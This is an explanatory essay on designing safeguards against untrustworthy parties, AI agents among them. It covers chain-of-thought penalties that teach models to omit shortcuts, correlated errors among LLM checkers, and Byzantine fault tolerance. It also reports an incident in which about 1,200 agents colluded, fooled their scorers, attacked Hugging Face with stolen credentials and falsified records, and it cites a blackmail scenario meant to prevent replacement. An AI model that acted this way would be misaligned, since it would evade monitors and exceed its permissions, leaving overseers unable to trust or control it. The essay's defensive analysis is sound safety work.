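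A penalty on written reasoning can have this effect because the model can avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.3 points on average and a shortcut earns 1 point, with a penalty of 0.8 if the reasoning mentions it. A shortcut that the reasoning mentions then earns 0.2 points, less than the honest attempt, while an unmentioned shortcut still earns 1 point, so training favours the unmentioned shortcut over both. The penalty reduces ε for the unmentioned shortcut to zero and leaves G unchanged.

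Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in disclosure, but it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what scored well. Even with the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training.

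Some models may be able to leave things out of their reasoning without such training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly sabotaged the simulated research project more often than any other model. The two results may be unrelated, but a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could defeat a monitor that depends on reading it.

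In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the sender can't avoid detection by saying less, because the recipient opens the circuit itself. A developer can do something similar by penalizing shortcuts detected in the finished work, for example by tests the model hasn't seen. This gives the model less incentive to hide its reasoning, provided that the developer doesn't use that reasoning to decide which attempts to penalize. If the developer reads the reasoning to find shortcuts and then trains against them, the training again mainly penalizes the model for disclosing them.

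Google cites its accidental result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. A company can still use the reasoning to stop an agent while it is running. If an agent writes that it is about to send a payment to the wrong account, a monitor can block the payment without lowering any training score. The company should then keep that record out of the next model's training data, or at least not use it in any score that would reward the model for omitting such statements from its reasoning.

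## Does a second checker make the system safer?

A designer can use penalties and monitoring to try to keep one party honest, and can also arrange the work so that one dishonest party isn't enough to cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder listed this second approach among their design principles as "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, one person's mistake or betrayal can't open it.

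How much safety a second checker adds depends on how often both checkers fail together. Two checkers that miss the same things are barely better than one, and AI models miss the same things surprisingly often.

### Two keys and three votes

Separation of duties splits a task into steps and gives them to different people. If one clerk adds suppliers to the payment list and another pays the invoices, a clerk who invents a supplier can't also pay it. The two-person rule requires two people for the same step, as when two managers had to open the Northern Bank's vault together. In voting among replicas, several computers do the same computation separately, and the system acts on the majority's answer.

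These safeguards replace the assumption that one particular party is honest with the weaker assumption that only a few parties will fail at once, so a thief needs an accomplice or a second victim.

Adding a second approver also gives one more person the power to block good requests. Suppose each approver approves 5% of bad requests and refuses 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, only 0.25% of bad requests get through, but 9.75% of good ones are refused. With three approvers and a majority vote, both error rates are about 0.7%.

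### Fewer than one third

In the Byzantine generals problem, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so a group of n computers can tolerate f Byzantine members only if n is at least 3f + 1. Signed messages remove this limit only if every message arrives within a known time, but on a real network a computer can't tell a late message from one that was never sent.

Suppose up to three computers out of ten may be Byzantine. Those three might stay silent, so the system can't wait for more than seven replies before it acts. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one honest computer belongs to both groups, and it won't support two contradictory decisions. With nine computers, two groups of six might share only three members, and all three could be Byzantine.

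The proof assumes, without justifying it, that fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine. This is reasonable when one company owns all the computers and they break down for unrelated reasons, but much less so when the members own the computers and each could gain by deviating. Clement, Napper and colleagues point out in *BAR Games* that deviating may take no more effort than downloading software from a website. For example, if students in a dormitory store backups for one another, a program that quietly deletes other people's files would save disk space for anyone who installed it. Most of the students might install it, and the guarantee would then no longer hold, even though nobody wanted to destroy the service.

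Designing only for selfish members doesn't solve the problem, because a single broken or malicious computer may then be enough to disrupt the system.

### Byzantine, altruistic and rational

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) introduces a model with three kinds of computer, or node, and a backup service built on it. Byzantine nodes may deviate from the protocol in any way, rational nodes deviate only when this increases their own net benefit, and altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when deviating would benefit them.

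The backup service doesn't need any altruistic nodes. Its guarantees hold if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes are Byzantine and the rest are rational. With eleven nodes, it can therefore tolerate three Byzantine ones, even if the other eight are all selfish.

The classic bound requires only ten nodes to tolerate three faulty ones. The protocol needs an eleventh because of a conflict of interest. Nodes take turns proposing the next command, and if the proposer is slow, the others have to finish the turn. A selfish proposer might delay them to get its own proposal accepted, so the protocol excludes it from those steps, leaving ten nodes to complete them.

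Clement and colleagues note that tolerating Byzantine nodes takes extra work from all the others, and selfish nodes won't volunteer for it. The service therefore has to make the work worthwhile. Its strongest tool is a proof of misbehaviour. If a node signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data in another signed message, the two messages prove it broke the promise, and every other node expels it.

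A node that fails to reply is harder to punish, because the node that contacted it can't prove it sent the request. The service can send such requests through a shared record that all the nodes maintain, so everyone can see which node failed to reply.

Nodes punish smaller lapses directly. A node that is waiting for a message refuses to deal with the sender until the message arrives. Nodes that send certain messages too early or too late must do extra work, which Aiyer and colleagues call penance. The protocol also removes some incentives to cheat. A node that claims it never received a proposal has to send a message as long as the longest possible proposal, so a false claim doesn't save it any bandwidth.

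In a trial with eleven nodes, one node backed up 100 MB to the other ten in under four minutes, and could recover the data even if three of them failed.

The guarantees depend on assumptions about nodes' motives and alliances. Designers must know how rational nodes measure benefit, because the penalties have to outweigh whatever a node gains by deviating. A node with a different goal, such as harming other users, counts as Byzantine, and so does a node that colludes. If four friends in a group of eleven agree to cover for one another, they exceed the limit of three Byzantine nodes, even if each would have followed the protocol alone.

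Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. Nobody can say with confidence what a model gains by deviating, and copies of one model may deviate together without agreeing to. A cautious designer would treat the copies as one party that may fail. Under that assumption, a system of eleven copies can't tolerate defection by the model, regardless of the tolerance the formula gives for eleven nodes.

### What correlation does to two approvers

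Checkers can fail together without colluding. Suppose two approvers each pass a bad request with probability p. The probability that both pass it is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If ρ = 0, their mistakes are independent, and if ρ = 1, they always make the same ones. The table shows the result when each approver passes 5% of bad requests.

| Correlation ρ | Bad requests that both approvers pass | Reduction compared with one approver |
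|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | none |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of bad requests that get through. At 0.5, the second approver passes more than half of the bad requests that the first has passed.

A second approver can make the system less safe, because people may check a request less carefully when they know somebody else will check it too. For example, an approver working alone might pass 5% of bad requests, while each approver in a pair passes 10%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the pair passes 5.5% of bad requests, which is more than the single approver would.

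Two approvers make correlated mistakes when they rely on the same forged invoice, learned the job from the same person or answer to the same impatient manager. An attacker who can try repeatedly will also look for requests that fool both, so a correlation measured on ordinary mistakes may understate the correlation during an attack.

### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the results. The calculations behind this method, called N-version programming, assumed that the programs would fail independently.

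In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

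Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Programmers at different universities still made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at the limited precision the programs used. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that people who work separately go wrong in the same places.

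Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that other applications might give different results. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents worked from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous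 parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the shared faults they examined.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. But by a rough calculation from the study's figures, the average for a group would have been below one if the failures had been independent, which is hundreds of times lower than the actual average.

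### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A second model may miss most of the bad requests that the first one misses, even if it comes from a different developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, while for people in a crowd it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Approving requests is a different task from forecasting, but if two approvers each passed 5% of bad requests and their mistakes had a correlation of 0.77, the average for the three pairs, 3.9% of bad requests would get past both.

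*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, unrelated models will choose it too, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this effect. When a company's models make the same mistake, replacing one may help if the models are too similar, but probably won't if the case itself is misleading.

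Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, but this result gives no reason to expect newer models to make more varied mistakes.

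### 1,200 agents in contact

These studies measured errors, but in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents deliberately broke the rules together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety lab Redwood Research.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, and the isolation it enforced between them had a flaw. About 1,200 agents found a way to use an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as set, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

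The fraction 700 out of 1,200 is not a general defection rate, because the agents that got in touch were mostly those with impossible exercises. The 700 participants were at most 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But 533 agents were already established on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

The difference between these two rates matters to anyone who wants agents to check each other. If each agent defected independently 3.5% of the time, three agents would all defect about once in 23,000 cases. But if you pick three agents at random from those 533, there is a more than 70% chance that all three joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the agents could read one another's plans.

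The agents' motives didn't fit the BAR model's definition of a rational party either. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that could help only the others. One agent still had a large budget for its own exercise but gave in to pressure to end its run early for such an experiment. A penalty that lowered only its own score would have had little effect on that decision.

The agents also believed that a model would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI had set up no such check. They cheated anyway, and many looked for ways to falsify the records because of this belief. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These entries were all small tests.

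### Refusals and vetoes

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned that it should go on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The other agents might have acted as a check, but this one used their participation as an excuse to continue.

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

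The agents had also developed a veto of their own. One wanted to email a real researcher for access to private data and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a person outside the exercise, and the first agent obeyed. The veto prevented that harm, but Wijk and colleagues think the agent that issued it probably took part in the attack. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. A rule requiring explicit approval would have stopped it, because silence would have counted as a refusal.

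None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human, and the investigators' search found between three and six that considered it. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of no alert would have been about one in 170,000. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. A company could at least give its agents an easy way to reach a person, although this wouldn't help with agents that think reporting is someone else's job.

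### An investigator from the same family

Wijk and colleagues also had a problem with a second checker. They had six days at OpenAI to study transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack.

Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it made the analysis worse by suggesting that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

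The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. An early search for deception had also missed the falsified records, which they found only on a later visit. They read selected passages themselves, but there was far too much material to check all of Sol's work.

The investigation had other limits. The transcripts and messages covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI supplied the data, chose which dates were in scope and could redact the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

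The large scale of the contact is well established, because the messages survive and people can count them. The findings about motives and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans are weaker, because they depend heavily on Sol's reading of other agents' reasoning.

### Choosing a second checker

A useful second checker has different weaknesses from the first, so another copy of the same model is a poor choice. The copy may also favour the same outcome as the first, as Claude models did when they mislabelled another Claude model's refusals in the tests by Lynch and colleagues. A model from another developer is probably better, but the measured correlations suggest that the improvement may be small. A person with access to the original documents, or a fixed rule such as a payment limit, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first checker.

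Designers also have to decide what happens when two checkers disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. This works well if stopping is safe, but the trains keep running when both programs make the same mistake.

A company can measure how often two checkers fail together by mixing harmless test requests that they ought to refuse into their ordinary work. Suppose each checker passes 5% of bad requests, and each trial uses 200 test requests. Both checkers should pass the same request about once every two trials if their mistakes are independent, and about five times per trial if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Testing each checker separately would find the same 5% rate in either case.

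Such a test measures shared mistakes, but not what happens when an agent tries to persuade its checker. The company can cut off other contact between them, but the checker still has to read the request. If the agent can explain at length why a payment is urgent, it can use the explanation to persuade the checker. A form that contains only an amount and an approved payee gives the agent much less opportunity to do this.

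## What does it cost to design for an enemy?

When a company lets its payment agent send the checker only an amount and an approved payee, it is treating the agent as a possible enemy. An honest agent then can't explain why an unusual payment is justified, so a supplier may wait longer for the money.

Designing for an enemy makes sense when the possible loss is large or permanent. For much everyday work it doesn't, and an organization may do better by giving the party fewer reasons to break the rules.

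### The case for assuming the worst

If a limit holds no matter what a party does, the designer doesn't have to work out why someone might break the rules. The limit holds whatever their motive, and it also covers honest mistakes.

The designer also does not have to estimate anyone's character. Such estimates are unreliable for both employees and AI models, and they go out of date. An employee may fall into debt, and a company may replace its agent's model overnight, but a cap on payments applies to the new model just as it did to the old one.

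AI control researchers design safeguards as if the model might be working against its operators. A related task is working out how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this task fifth for cost-effectiveness in AI security.

A designer can guard against people or agents without accusing them. A bank that requires two managers to open its vault may think highly of both, and a company can put a hard limit on an agent that will probably never defect.

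### The price of checking everything

If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the checking takes about 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, that costs $2,000 a day, or $2 a request, and every request is delayed until someone has checked it.

Whether the reviewers are worth their cost depends on the losses they prevent. If one request in 10,000 is a defection that would lose $500, the average loss without review is $50 a day, and the reviewers cost 40 times that. If each defection would lose $1 million, the average loss is $100,000 a day, which is 50 times what the reviewers cost. The break-even point is $20,000 per defection, assuming the reviewers catch every one.

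*Act or Escalate?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for an agent that can carry out its own decision or pass it to a person. The agent should pass it on when the risk of an error outweighs the value of the person's time. An agent that always passes decisions on saves no work, while an overconfident one carries out decisions it should have passed on. Models differed widely in how they made this choice, even within one family, and neither size nor architecture explained the differences.

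The case for assuming the worst has a weakness, which is that deciding whether to pay for a guarantee against an enemy usually requires an estimate of how likely the party is to defect, even though the guarantee itself does not. At a defection rate of one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, reviewing in the example would pay for itself if each defection caused a loss of $200.

Restrictions can also make the party less useful. Full protection under FIDES cut an agent's completion rate from 84% to 50%. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured a similar trade-off with programming tasks. It altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests from the models nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models then did worse on the original tasks.

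Letting the models read the tests but not change them was a better compromise. It restored the honest performance and stopped the models from passing by editing the tests. They could still cheat in other ways, such as writing a program that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer.

When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit their work after a failure, the average success rate on honest tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%. A designer who expected an enemy would remove resubmission and give up the three-point gain on honest tasks.

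### When control reduces effort

People may also respond to control by cooperating less. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game, with one player acting as an employer and the other as a worker. The employer could set a minimum level of performance or leave the choice to the worker, who then decided how much to do. Most workers did less when the employer set a minimum, and most of those workers said they took it as a sign of distrust.

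Control didn't always leave the employer worse off, because the employer's earnings didn't steadily rise or fall as control got stronger. Suppose, as an invented example, that seven of ten workers would freely do 20 units of extra work each and the other three would do none, for a total of 140. If the employer sets a minimum of 5, the three idle workers do 5 each, but five of the willing ones take offence and cut back to 10, so the total falls to 105. If the minimum is 15, the three idle workers and the five offended ones all do 15, and the total rises to 160. A low minimum can therefore lose more work from offended workers than it gains from idle ones, while a high enough minimum can produce a net gain.

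Later experiments reproduced the basic effect. One of them divided the players into groups and found that workers also gave more to employers from their own group. But the share of people who react badly to control has varied between laboratories in different countries, and evidence is mixed on whether the hidden costs are usually large enough to cancel the benefits of control.

The game measured generosity, which matters to security because an organization depends on help that controls can't force people to give. An employee who feels distrusted may obey every rule but not bother to report a strange email or a colleague's odd behaviour. The game doesn't show that access controls make employees steal.

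If the harm comes from feeling singled out, the way an organization introduces a control should matter. A payment limit that applies to everyone, including the director, probably signals less distrust than one a manager imposes on a single clerk. Whether AI agents respond similarly is unknown. An agent might work less well under tight limits because it lacks files it needs, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would take offence.

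### Giving employees fewer reasons to turn

In CERT's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) contrast constraints, monitoring and punishment with "positive incentives" that make employees want to cooperate, such as fair pay, flexible hours, recognition and supportive managers. They think organizations need both, but warn that relying too heavily on the former can alienate staff and make the threat worse.

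They began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders had done deliberate harm, and rated each insider's attitudes on scales from −2 to +2. All three felt unsupported by their organization, but only two were disengaged from their work. Only one got on badly with colleagues; the other two stayed on fairly good terms with theirs while betraying their organization and country.

Moore and colleagues then surveyed people who worked on insider threats, one from each organization, and got 23 usable responses. On five-point scales, each extra point of perceived support was associated with about one point less cyber-related misbehaviour (a slope of −1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fair treatment was −0.35.

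This is weak evidence that support prevents misbehaviour. The respondents estimated both how supported their colleagues felt and how often they misbehaved, so someone who disliked the employer might have given negative answers to both. Only 22% answered every question. Misbehaviour could also reduce support, for example if a series of thefts leads managers to treat everyone with suspicion. Moore and colleagues say that the result doesn't generalize to other organizations and that they still need to find out whether the relationship is causal.

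They also built a simulation of a workforce of about 1,000, in which roughly 150 people are disgruntled at any time and 0.2% of those attack each year. That gives six incidents in 20 years. If employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover their satisfaction 50% faster, incidents fall by half. The model's design ensures that incidents would fall, because every attacker starts out as a disgruntled employee. It leaves out attackers who aren't disgruntled, such as a manager whose family has been kidnapped or a contented employee who steals.

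Even if the simulation is right, three incidents remain, and the model sets no limit on the damage from each. The Software Engineering Institute's *Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations* (2021) therefore recommends such practices as a complement to command-and-control measures. There is still a good case for these practices, because earlier research links them to better performance and lower staff turnover.

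### A way out for AI agents

A designer can give an AI agent an acceptable way out of a conflict. In 2025 Wiser Human, which develops safeguards for AI agents, tried this in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. The study drew on situational crime prevention and used Anthropic's blackmail scenario with ten models and 66,600 samples.

Without any safeguard, the models took the harmful action in 38.73% of samples. The rate fell to 1.21% when they had an escalation channel, which let them report a concern and guaranteed that somebody independent would pause the matter and review it. Adding a notice about compliance lowered the rate further, to 0.85%. Per 10,000 samples, the channel prevented about 3,750 harmful actions and the notice another 36.

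These results are striking for a measure that requires no retraining, but they come from one scenario and old models. The channel also suited that scenario unusually well, because the model blackmailed the executive to prevent its own replacement, and a guaranteed pause offered much of the same benefit. The model may have respected the rules no more than before and found an easier way to achieve the same goal.

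A guaranteed pause also gives the agent some power over the organization. A manipulated agent could delay decisions by reporting false concerns. Wiser Human worries that future agents might, more subtly, report selectively to discredit people who could later threaten the agents' autonomy.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested the idea in a different setting and with newer models. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. A model could cheat by writing the expected answers directly into its program or by changing the tests. The baseline cheating rate was 23.6%. It fell to 15.0% with a reporting tool, 9.7% with a written policy against cheating and 5.3% with both. A brief instruction not to cheat, without the tool or the policy, lowered the rate only to 16.9%.

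The combination did not detectably reduce the share of problems that models solved. They solved 52.5% with it and 50.6% without it, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a loss of about five percentage points. The reports were also useful, because almost all of them identified the fault correctly.

Models varied widely around this average. With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated in 45 runs each, while the other two, both Gemini models, cheated in about 21% of their runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more than at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy. Gomez had screened out six other models because they already seldom cheated, so the baseline doesn't represent models in general. Zhong and colleagues had found a similar difference between models when they let them flag an impossible task for a person and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54%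 to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

A student report from Uppsala University, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), then showed how fragile such measures can be. Matter asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately get, so the tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or tampered with the tests. Matter used Gomez's reporting tool and policy, then added stronger measures. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in cheating.

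| Measures | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy, tool and a rule against faking packages | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop, with a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the tool when it was the only measure. The agents needed a rule that named the forbidden behaviour, and Qwen also needed a clear way to stop. With the direct instruction but no tool, Qwen cheated in only three of 16 runs, and in the other 13 it kept working until it ran out of steps.

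The most effective measures then failed in another agent system, Repo2Run, where Qwen cheated in all 16 runs. It still cheated in 13 after Matter changed how it called its tools, and stopped only after he also replaced a prompt that emphasized passing the tests. A company can't assume that a measure that worked in one product will work in the next, even with the same model. In an earlier experiment, an agent quoted the rule against replacement packages and then built one anyway, describing this as "providing the missing dependency".

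### Fewer defections or smaller losses?

An escalation channel or a better manager can make defection less frequent, which lowers the average loss, but neither limits the damage if the party defects anyway. Even a test that finds no cheating can't rule out a substantial rate of it. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, no cheating in 45 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 6%, and none in 16 runs with a rate as high as 17%.

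Enforced limits, by contrast, hold regardless of the agent's motives but don't change them. The payment service capped a company's losses at $20,000, but an agent under pressure to steal would still be under that pressure and might try every day.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of defecting in a given year and, if it defected with no limit in place, would take $1 million. Suppose also that an escalation channel cuts the chance of defection to 1%.

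| Safeguards | Largest loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Escalation channel | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment limit | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | $20,000 | $200 |

The last row depends on an estimate that could be badly wrong. If the channel has no effect, as happened with the reporting tool on its own in Matter's tests, a company with both safeguards still loses at most $20,000, and $2,000 on average. A company that relied on the channel alone is back to losing $100,000 on average.

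Restrictions on an agent sometimes make its task impossible, and an agent that can't finish its task may look for a way around them. Gomez reports that OpenAI's review of the attack on Hugging Face listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the problems that contributed to it. The exercises no model had solved before made up 22% of the set but 93% of what the agents discussed on their message board. A designer who adds a restriction should therefore also give the agent a permitted way to stop and report that the restriction is blocking its work.

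But the limit should hold even if the agent chooses not to use that exit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never alerted a person.

### Choosing an assumption for each action

A designer can make different assumptions about the same party for different tasks, such as treating an agent as a colleague when it sorts messages and as a possible enemy when it moves money. The choice depends on how much harm a defection would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much the designer knows about the party's behavior in comparable situations.

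When an action could ruin the organization or cause serious, irreversible harm, the designer should assume the other party is an enemy, however good its record, because there may be no later successes to make up for the loss.

For other actions, the designer can compare costs. Let L be the loss from one defection, including repairs, and let c be the cost of guarding one action. Let u be the highest defection rate that the evidence can't rule out. The guard is worth paying for if

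u × L > c.

If a party has completed n comparable actions without defecting, a cautious estimate of the probability that it defects on the next one, u, is about 3/n. After 3,000 such actions, u is 0.1%, so a $2 review is worthwhile only if a defection would cost more than $2,000. If there is no comparable record, the cautious choice is u = 1, which treats the party as an enemy until it builds a record.

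An agent's earlier actions should count as comparable only if they involved similar stakes and the same model, and a monitor would have caught a defection. An agent that starts reading messages from strangers also needs a new track record, since somebody else may now be choosing its actions.

If an agent sorts customer questions into folders, moving a misfiled question might cost the company about $1 in staff time, while checking each one beforehand might cost $2. Checking every question then isn't worthwhile at any level of suspicion, even u = 1. Instead, the company can let the agent mark questions it is unsure about and have someone check 30 random questions a day. If the agent misfiles 10% of questions, that sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.

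This task is low-stakes only because the agent can do so little. If it could also send replies or export customer records, a defection might cost far more than $1, so the company needs to enforce the agent's narrow permissions. Some messages, such as a report that a product has caught fire, also shouldn't depend on the agent's choice of folder. A fixed rule could send a person a copy of any message that mentions fire.

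Suppose an agent maintains the maximum doses that a hospital's drug pumps will accept. A wrong number could kill a patient, so the hospital should design as if the agent were an enemy, even after thousands of correct updates. The agent can propose a new maximum but has no permission to change the pumps. A pharmacist checks the proposed number against the manufacturer's document and approves only that number for that drug.

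Caution here can harm patients as well as cost money. If an existing maximum is dangerously high and the correction has to wait until morning, the delay could kill a patient. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the agent call the pharmacist on duty at any hour. A false alarm would waste a few minutes of the pharmacist's time, and the agent still couldn't change a dose.
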